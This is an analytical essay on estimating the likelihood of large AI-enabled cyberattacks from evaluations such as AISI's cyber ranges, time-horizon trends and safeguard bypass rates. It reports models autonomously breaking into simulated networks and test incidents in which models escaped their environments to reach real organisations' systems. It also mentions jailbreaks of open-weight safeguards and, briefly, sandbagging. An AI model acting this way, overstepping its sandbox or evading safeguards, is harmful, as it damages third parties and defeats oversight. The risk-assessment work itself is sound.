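# Estimating the Likelihood of Large-Scale AI-Enabled Cyberattacks from Capability Evaluations

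## What a likelihood estimate claims and what it is built from

AI developers and government institutes test how well AI models can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and work their way through a network. Many people then use the results to judge how likely large cyberattacks have become. That judgement requires predicting what criminals and states will do to other people's computers, often within the year, while the tests only measure a model under controlled conditions. The prediction needs information that no test of a model contains, such as who the attackers are, what stops them now, and how often large attacks happened before.

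In March 2026, *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the US news site Axios, reported a judgement of this kind. According to the column, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was privately warning senior government officials that its then-unreleased model, Mythos, "makes large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026". An unnamed source briefed on the coming models thought a large attack could happen that year.

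Nobody could check the warning as reported. "Much more likely" needs a comparison, and Axios reported none. It might mean more likely than in 2025, than in a 2026 without Mythos, or than in a world without AI. The column also didn't say how big an attack must be to count as large-scale. It gave a deadline, the end of 2026, but no probability, so neither a year without a large attack nor a single large attack would show whether the claim was right. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers thought it unclear how much the new models raised the chance of a catastrophic attack.

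### Which attacks, and what AI has to do with them

A large-scale cyberattack is an attack, or one linked campaign, whose damage reaches many organisations or a national service. Lawmakers and researchers set the threshold differently. Under the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), a law on network security, a large-scale incident is one that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two member states. Other thresholds are based on economic damage. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked forecasters about attacks causing at least $10 billion in damage. They note that SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, uses a threshold of $1 billion, while the developer OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion.

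These cut-offs pick out very different events. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a case in which criminals broke into a provider of online software and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. That attack is large-scale when judged by reach, but it almost certainly falls below a $10 billion cut-off. Someone could expect several attacks with that reach every year and still, without contradiction, give a $10 billion attack only a few percent chance, so a likelihood without a stated cut-off is close to meaningless.

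"AI-enabled" is looser still. In its weakest sense it means that the attackers used AI somewhere, so a reader can't tell from the label alone how much of the work the AI did. In the CSIS essay *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Jiwon Lim cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike, which found 89 percent more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but adds that most of those attacks relied on existing methods. The FBI used a similar label in December 2026, when it warned of "SI-enabled campaigns" since October against several critical infrastructure sectors, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

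In a stronger sense, "AI-enabled" means that without AI the attack would have failed or nobody would have tried it. A claim that AI increases the likelihood of attacks needs this sense, because an attack that would have happened anyway adds nothing to the rate. Showing that AI was necessary is hard. Most evidence that attackers have taken up AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence (evidence about who attackers are and how they work). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these sources rarely permit confident attribution, because a trend may come from AI or from something unrelated.

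AI can also run the attack itself. In most of the operations that Anthropic described in its misuse report, AI agents carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Whether AI runs an attack is a separate question from whether the attack needed AI. A well-staffed state service may give AI agents work that its own people could have done. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies that CSIS describes, a single operator personally directed every stage, yet got much further than they could have without AI.

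### Likelihood, risk and the starting point

The likelihood of an attack is the chance that at least one event of a stated kind happens in a stated period. Risk also includes the size of the loss; the EU directive defines it as a combination of magnitude and likelihood. In an example from Halstead and Righetti, an attack that has a 20 percent chance of happening in a year and would cause $10 billion in damage carries an expected loss of $2 billion. A 2 percent chance of a $100 billion attack carries the same expected loss. Someone setting an insurance premium may treat the two alike, even though the first attack is ten times as likely to happen that year.

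A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per year in the past. For self-spreading attacks that destroy data, the usual examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. Risk modellers often work instead from a baseline, which is an estimate for an imagined world with less AI, and that world differs between studies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, assume a world where AI gives attackers negligible help. Halstead and Righetti, who surveyed forecasters in 2025 and early 2026, asked them to assume no further improvement in AI. Only their baseline includes whatever help AI was already giving attackers by then, so "three times the baseline" would mean different things in the two studies.

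Uplift is the increase in what an attacker achieves with AI over the baseline of what the same attacker achieves without it. Anthropic's investigators look for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift: a higher chance of success per attack, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims.

A capability evaluation is a controlled test of what a model can do, in this case how well it can find and exploit software weaknesses or break into networks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) covers several kinds, from question-and-answer tests of security knowledge to "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These tests produce a score for the model. Estimating uplift requires comparing attackers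 who have the model with attackers who don't.

Because nobody knows when attackers will have a given capability, some researchers ask for a conditional estimate, a probability that assumes something else is true. Halstead and Righetti asked their forecasters to suppose a study had found that frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write the most powerful kind of exploit within three months. (An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw, or vulnerability, to break in.) An overall forecast must also account for how likely the condition is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a large attack a 15 percent chance if the condition holds and 5 percent if it does not. If the condition has a 30 percent chance of holding, the overall probability is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5, or 8 percent, so quoting 15 percent as the forecast would nearly double it.

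### Who might attack

A threat actor is a person, criminal group or state that carries out cyberattacks. Halstead and Righetti use a scale from the research institute RAND to sort threat actors into five classes by the most demanding operation each could carry out. The head counts come from their own small survey, so they are rough.

| Class | Typical members | Largest operation they can mount | Estimated number |
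|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | About 1 million |
| TA2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| TA3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | 100–1,000 |
| TA4 | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | 10–50 |
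| TA5 | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | About 5 |

Halstead and Righetti count each state as one actor, however many hacking teams it runs. The increase in the table's counts explains much of the worry about AI. If only states can do something, a few dozen actors can do it. The number rises to hundreds if criminal groups learn how, and to tens of thousands if individual professionals do. The number of attacks may not rise in proportion.

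### The basic chain

The simplest way to get from attackers to attacks is to multiply:

expected large attacks per year = actors able × share willing × attempts per actor × chance that an attempt succeeds at scale

"Able" here means able to mount an attempt at all, and "at scale" means that the damage exceeds the estimate's cut-off. Published models divide the chain differently. Murray and colleagues use the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. Halstead and Righetti multiply, for each class of actor, the chance that the class is capable by the chance that at least one member is willing. They write that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of actors might have been better.

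This example of the chain uses invented numbers. Suppose 40 actors can attempt an attack, 5 percent of them are willing, each willing actor tries twice a year, and 5 percent of attempts succeed at scale. The expected rate is 40 × 0.05 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 large attacks a year, or one every five years on average.

Now suppose AI raises the number of able actors tenfold, to 400. If the newcomers are as good as the original 40, the total also rises tenfold, to 2 large attacks a year. But if the newcomers can break into a single company but can't spread further, so that only one in 10,000 of their attempts succeeds at scale, the 360 of them make 36 attempts a year and add 0.0036 large attacks a year.

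| Invented case | Actors able | Share willing | Attempts per willing actor | Average chance of success at scale | Large attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 5% | 2 | 5% | 0.200 |
| Tenfold more actors, equally good | 400 | 5% | 2 | 5% | 2.000 |
| Tenfold more actors, newcomers cannot spread | 400 | 5% | 2 | 0.51% | 0.204 |

In the last row, one factor rises tenfold but the total rises by less than 2 percent. The multiplication still holds, but the average chance of success has fallen sharply because the bottleneck was the ability to spread, which AI did not improve. Raising only the first factor would have overestimated the total about tenfold. Changing one factor alone can also underestimate the total. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that AI capabilities tend to rise together across the steps of an attack, whereas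 most current risk models treat the factors as independent. If AI had also given the newcomers the ability to spread, the middle row would be closer to the truth.

Phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails, offers an early real case. ChatGPT, which writes fluent emails at almost no cost, came out in November 2022, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, did not find the expected surge. Reports of phishing to the FBI's complaint centre did not increase notably in 2023. An industry group's count dropped suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools.

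The chain yields an expected number of attacks, which must then be converted into a likelihood. If large attacks occur independently at an expected rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. At three times that rate, 0.6 a year, the chance is about 45 percent. Most people would call that "much more likely", but the year would still probably pass without a large attack. A single year's outcome is therefore weak evidence about a warning like the one in March 2026, even after someone has fixed the cut-off and the comparison.

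### From a test result to a likelihood

Evaluators seldom observe any of the four factors directly; they usually have only a score. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on broadly regarded benchmark scores as insufficient for risk modelling, because scores help to show whether a capability exists but are much less useful for judging how likely anyone is to use it. An argument from "this model did well in the test" to "large attacks are now more likely" rests on five further premises, whether or not the person making it states them.

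1. The test reflects real attacks. A model that breaks into practice systems would do about as well against working networks, with their odd configurations and the people who watch over them.
2. Attackers will obtain the capability, and within the period of the estimate. They might get past the developer's safeguards, meaning its refusals, monitoring and access limits. They might also use an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run without those safeguards.
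3. The capability was what held them back. Some actors already had the motive and everything else they needed, and lacked only what the model now supplies.
4. Defenders do not offset it. The same model can find flaws for the people who repair them, and the premise is that repairs and better detection will not cancel the attackers' gain within the period.
5. The starting rate is known, at least roughly, for attacks above the chosen cut-off.

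The premises about testing, access, bottlenecks and defence together determine how much the rate of attacks changes. Converting that change into a probability also requires the starting rate. Tripling a rate of one large attack per century gives only about a 3 percent chance in any given year, while tripling a rate of one every five years gives the 45 percent above. Anthropic's reported warning that attacks had become "much more likely" was about the change, and the officials who heard it also needed the starting rate to plan for 2026.

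## What cyber capability evaluations measure

Most tests of hacking ability cover only one part of an attack, because one part is easy to set up and score. In a real intrusion, the attacker finds a weakness, turns it into a working exploit, moves from the first machine to others and eventually reaches something worth stealing or breaking, often while defenders try to stop them. Evaluators have built tests that cover more and more of this sequence, and what a good score means depends on how much of it the test covers.

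### Tests of single skills

The simplest evaluations are knowledge tests, in which the model answers written questions about security. A high score shows that the model can recall and explain what a trained person would know, but not that it can act on that knowledge. A model may describe a technique correctly and then get stuck when its first command returns an error. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, started with chat-based tests in 2023 and has since moved to tasks that the model has to carry out.

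Capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to break into a practice system, are the usual next step. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete the expert puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Public collections also exist, such as Cybench, whose 40 professional puzzles some risk models use as an input.

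A solved puzzle is evidence that the model can find and exploit a flaw without step-by-step instructions. But someone designed the puzzle to have a solution, so there is always a reason to keep searching, whereas an attacker looking at a real system can't be sure there is a flaw to find. Each puzzle also tests only a few skills, and skills don't all improve together. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, scores them separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, or getting past defences unnoticed, the two models scored 52 and 51 percent.

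Other benchmarks use flaws from real software. ExploitGym has 898 of them, taken from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to develop it into a working exploit. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the field, reports that in the strongest configurations Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 (17 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13 percent). ExploitBench also tests whether a model can develop a complete exploit "given a vulnerability", according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on it. The difference between 17 and 100 percent is not a trend, because the models, the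 tasks and the definitions of success all differ.

Passing one of these benchmarks is closer to what criminals do when they exploit flaws that a software maker has announced but some customers haven't yet fixed. But the evaluator still tells the model what the flaw is, and finding it can be most of the work. Siddik cites an older experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of a set of critical, publicly known flaws when given their published descriptions, and 7 percent without them. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the gap may be much smaller today. The experiment is still a good reason to check what information a model was given before interpreting its score.

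Evaluators give a model much less information when they test it on live software, because nobody knows in advance where the flaws are or whether there are any. Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable, previously unknown vulnerabilities in browser and operating system targets. Irregular judged that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, although it didn't succeed against fully hardened ones.

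When a model searches for unknown flaws in real software, the usual worry that a test is artificial mostly disappears. The results are hard to quantify, though, because evaluators don't know how many flaws exist and so can't say what fraction the model found. If it finds none, the model may be weak or the code may be good. Finding a flaw is also far from attacking an organisation. An attacker with a new browser exploit still has to deliver it to the right people and then get through the systems behind the browser.

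### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with some access to the network, so the tests don't cover how it gets that access. Experts build the machines, services and weaknesses, and arrange them so that each step of the attack makes the next one possible.

The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model works as an agent with a standard collection of security tools. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next. It can use up to 100 million tokens per run (a token is a fragment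 of text the model reads or writes, often a word or part of one).

AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. LLM Pentest Papers, an online research catalogue, gives 14 hours in its summary of the institute's earlier paper. Neither figure comes from timing people. The difference between them matters to anyone using such figures to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model can complete.

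Progress on this range was slow at first. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps per run and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. With the full budget of 100 million tokens, it averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

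In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 runs (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten runs are too few to show much about the improvement over the April version. If the two versions were equally good, their results would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time by chance.

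The May version's result on a second range, Cooling Tower, is more persuasive. No model had completed this simulation of an industrial control system before the May version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed, but AISI warned that this did not show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office-computing part of the network and never properly reached the rest.

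Completion rates on a long chain can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose that each of 32 steps succeeds independently and that one failure ends the run. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would finish about 3 percent of its runs, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would finish about 72 percent. Real agents can back up and retry, so this calculation understates their completion rates, but a model can still fail almost every run on a range shortly before its successors finish it most of the time. This is one reason to look at the average number of steps completed as well as the completion rate.

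AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had network access. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, so it built harder ranges.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from the hardest of these. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

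The most important change was that Zero Energy had no intended attack route. In The Last Ones, the designers left a chain of weaknesses for the model to discover. In Zero Energy, they tried to follow good defensive practice, so any way in would be one they hadn't intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate administrative domains, for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. The protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login credentials for that network. The institute told them only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain.

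| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per solve | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used that time, although the typical run took about three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months the institute needed to design, build and secure the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it. The useful comparison would be with human attackers on the same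 network, but the coverage gives no such figure.

The way the models got in may matter more than their speed. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its ranges before. A model can succeed on a range with a planted route by recognising a familiar weakness and applying the familiar technique, but that wasn't enough here.

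GPT-5.6 Sol's results help show how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The model almost finished The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI can't quantify the difference in difficulty and allows that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI was also surprised that another model solved Zero Energy so soon. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the UK's AI minister said that nobody had expected this until 2027.

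The costs are low enough to affect an estimate of who could attack. On the scale of threat actors used earlier, hobbyist hackers can mount operations costing up to $1,000, and the median run of either Astra model costs well under that. A hobbyist with an unrestricted copy of the model could therefore afford a typical run, but a range doesn't test whether hobbyists can get such a copy.

### What the simulated networks leave out

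The largest omission is human defenders. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team to watch for alarms and respond to them. The Last Ones had even less defense, since the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alerts. A range of this kind measures whether a model can find a way through, but not whether it could do so without being detected or keep its access after someone noticed.

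How much this matters depends on how likely defenders are to catch and stop an attack at each step, which nobody has measured. Suppose a model gets every step of a 32-step attack technically right, and the chance of being stopped is the same at each step. If that chance is 1 percent, the attack succeeds 72 percent of the time, but if it is 5 percent, the attack succeeds 19 percent of the time. Both chances are invented, but both seem possible, and a perfect score on an undefended range is compatible with either. Irregular's evasion scores barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason not to assume that stealth has improved as much as other skills.

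The models also had an unintended advantage in Zero Energy. A router configuration error let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no credentials, but the test in effect began from what security staff call assumed compromise, where the attacker already has a foothold inside. The result is therefore weaker evidence about breaking in from outside, but it remains largely sound as evidence about what happens after a foothold, which attackers can get in other ways, such as by tricking an employee. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9.

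Some smaller departures from reality also made the attack easier. The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. Zorz notes that AISI switched off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well inside a simulated network.

It is hard to say whether the network's size makes the test easier or harder than attacking a real company. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks, and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that companies accumulate. An attacker in a real company would have more to search through and more chances to make mistakes, but would also find more ways in, because people reuse passwords and postpone updates. I doubt that a tidy network built by experts in five months is an easier target than the average company in every respect. The models also had no internet access during the test, so they couldn't look anything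 up.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and states that the results don't reflect public use. Safeguards can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

Disabling safeguards is the right way to measure capability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. An estimate of attack likelihood has to account for safeguards, but only once. Lowering the test result because safeguards were off, and then lowering the estimated chance that attackers get an unrestricted model, counts the same protection twice.

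### Budgets, scaffolding and saturated tests

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are, including the budget, which limits how long an agent may work in tokens, steps, time or money. Every evaluation has one, but until late 2025 budgets hardly affected scores because models got stuck early. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular reported that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

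The success rate rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5 percent at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million. That increase takes between four and five doublings, so each adds a little over 5 points, and one more, to 100 million, would bring the model to about 35 percent. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would have reported that the model nearly always fails.

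On The Last Ones, the curves were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. On Zero Energy, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. If the institute had applied the 50-million-token cap it used for its harder capture-the-flag puzzles, it would have recorded at least half of the twelve successes as failures.

AISI had too few runs to estimate exact success rates, and couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software. It also mentions results from the evaluator METR suggesting that this kind of scaling may not hold for all software engineering tasks. Because the gains come from doublings, raising the success rate on a hard task by another 5 points costs as much as everything spent on the attempt so far.

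An attacker would care less about the success rate than about the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the token budget per run is very small, this cost is high because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Evaluators can estimate the cost of an attack better by looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success than by testing at a single arbitrary cap. A run using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so three successes in ten such runs would cost roughly $280 each.

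A model that fails most of the time could still be a cheap tool for breaking in, but only if a failed attempt loses the attacker nothing but money, as in a cyber range. On a real network, the first failed attempt might lead defenders to fix the vulnerability that a later attempt would have exploited. An attacker with many possible targets can avoid this problem by trying each one once.

Evaluators may also get less out of a model than attackers would. Zorz reports that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results could be improved by a bigger budget, a human steering the agent, or better scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to organise its work. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is needed to estimate uplift. A skilled criminal who used Astra for the difficult parts, and took over when it went wrong, might do better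 than Astra alone. Researchers also study sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability in a test, although nothing in these results points to it.

The last problem is saturation, which occurs when models pass a test so reliably that their scores no longer show which is more capable. A pass rate then gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. For example, a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still pass 12 runs out of 12 about one time in twenty, so twelve passes support only the claim that the rate is above roughly 78 percent.

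More runs would narrow that down, but they wouldn't show how much harder the network could have been before the model started to fail, which is the larger uncertainty. Two models that pass every run might be equally good, or one might be able to break into far better defended networks. This is why AISI, in the statement that Geo News quoted, asks readers to treat the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

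Cyber evaluations have saturated quickly. Expert capture-the-flag puzzles went from impossible for models to mostly solved in a year. Scores on ExploitBench and two of Irregular's skill categories have reached 100 percent, and The Last Ones went from its first completion to near-saturation within months. The newest models saturated Zero Energy the first time the institute used it. Its pass rates still separate older models from newer ones, and completion times still separate GPT-6.2 from GPT-6, since GPT-6.2 needed little more than a third of the time. But the next model will probably pass every run too, and the range would then give no warning of further progress.

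### Do the results carry over to real attacks?

The premise was that a model that can break into practice systems would do about as well against real networks. This looks sound for small, poorly defended organisations, at least once the attacker has a foothold. AISI had already judged this to be true of Mythos Preview in April, and later models have done better on harder networks.

Accidents in testing give some direct evidence that the skills work outside the simulation. Siddik reviews two sets of incidents that companies disclosed in 2026. In one, an OpenAI evaluation reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the other, Anthropic's models, while working on capture-the-flag exercises, got onto the public internet and accessed the systems of real organisations on three occasions. The accounts are preliminary and come from the companies involved.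 They can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they don't count the systems that resisted a break-in.

Zero Energy is good evidence for the premise on well-secured networks that nobody is watching closely, with some allowance for the foothold and the missing protections. It suggests that standard hardening alone would not stop an unrestricted model. The premise may also hold for networks with a competent security team, but the tests described here provide almost no evidence either way.

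In the basic chain from attackers to attacks, range results help estimate how many actors can mount an attack, but they are much less informative about the chance that an attempt succeeds at scale. Each range simulates one company, whereas a large-scale cyberattack has to reach many organisations or disrupt a national service. In the invented example of the chain, the chance of success at scale was 5 percent. Replacing it with the 100 percent from Zero Energy would multiply the expected number of large attacks by twenty, even though that test had a single victim and no defenders.

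## When attackers and defenders obtain a measured capability

A test result shows what a model could do when evaluators tested it, often with its safeguards switched off. The likelihood of attacks depends on when criminals and states get an equally capable model they can use freely, and on when defenders repair the flaws such a model would find. If the repairs come first, even an alarming capability may change the rate of attacks very little.

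### How researchers build a time horizon

Researchers track the growth of hacking skills mainly through time horizons. METR developed the method for software engineering, and others have applied it to cyber tasks. They collect tasks that range from trivial to very long and time human experts on them. The expert's time becomes the length of the task. They then run each model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its results. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so the curve slopes down from near 100 percent towards zero. A standard choice is

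chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is h. Its 80 percent horizon is the length at which (t/h)^b equals 1/4, so if b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one. METR's software results for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, come close to this ratio. The discussion *How far behind are open models*, on the forum LessWrong, gives them as 58 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent.

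Finally, the researchers plot the horizons of the best models against time and fit an exponential curve, which gives a doubling time.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this method to the institute's single-skill tasks, with an 80 percent success threshold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A typical result is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the collection.

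In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* called an upper bound. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. In contrast, *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in the heading above its discussion of the same two models that capabilities "remain on trend".

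More data on those two models wouldn't settle this, because they had saturated the test. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token cap. Without the cap, AISI couldn't calculate horizons for the latest models.

Other groups get similar doubling times. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about 5 months using five public benchmarks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The firm estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

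The groups agree much less about the horizons. In mid-2025, Peters put the 50 percent horizon of the best models at 6 minutes, while AISI put it at over an hour. The token budget also makes a big difference. Lyptus measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million. The increase is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's own estimate of the recent rate.

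### Extrapolating the trend

To find when a trend reaches a given horizon, multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings needed:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / starting horizon)

Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025 with a 16-minute horizon. To reach eight hours, a full working day, that horizon would have to grow 30-fold, which takes 4.9 doublings.

| 80 percent horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 4.7 months | Date if doubling takes 8 months | Difference |
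|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.9 | June 2026 | January 2027 | 6 months |
| 8 hours | 4.9 | August 2027 | January 2029 | 16 months |
| 40 hours | 7.2 | July 2028 | July 2030 | 24 months |

AISI made the two estimates three months apart, but their dates for the eight-hour horizon differ by 16 months. The gap grows with every doubling, so longer extrapolations depend more on the choice of estimate.

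Both projected dates for the eight-hour horizon were probably far too late, because Mythos Preview was solving every task of eight hours or more by spring 2026. Part of the error comes from starting from Sonnet 4.5, which was not quite the best cyber model at the time. But doubling its starting horizon only moves the earlier date up to April 2027, which is still about a year late.

This is a good reason to accept AISI's statement that its curve "is not a future prediction". The curve describes a few past models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would have put the eight-hour horizon between June and October 2027. That range shows how much the estimate depends on any single model, not how much the pace might change. A line drawn now from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview would give a doubling time of about a month and a half, but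 a forecast based on it might be just as wrong, by predicting progress that is too fast.

Even if the trend held exactly, it would be hard to forecast attacks from it because no one knows which horizon matters. The data give no reason to think that criminals are waiting for a model that can do eight hours of expert work rather than three or thirty, and AISI does not claim to know how a horizon translates into success against defended systems.

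### How attackers get the capability

Attackers can get a frontier capability soonest by using the developer's own model. Once a company releases a model, anyone who can get around its safeguards has the capability without waiting for another company to match it. AISI said in its trends report that it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to get around the safeguards differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

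Criminals can also use somebody else's access, by taking over a customer's account or buying from a reseller that doesn't vet its buyers. The model's safeguards still apply, and the developer can close the account if it notices. Stealing the model's parameters would avoid both problems, but it requires breaking into an AI company, which is probably beyond most criminal groups.

Open-weight release takes longer but gives attackers much more control. They can run the model unmonitored, and the developer can't withdraw it. They can also train away its refusals, though this may be unnecessary with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai released in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.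 The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI had a similar experience. They met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to write browser exploits and described the work as a security exercise.

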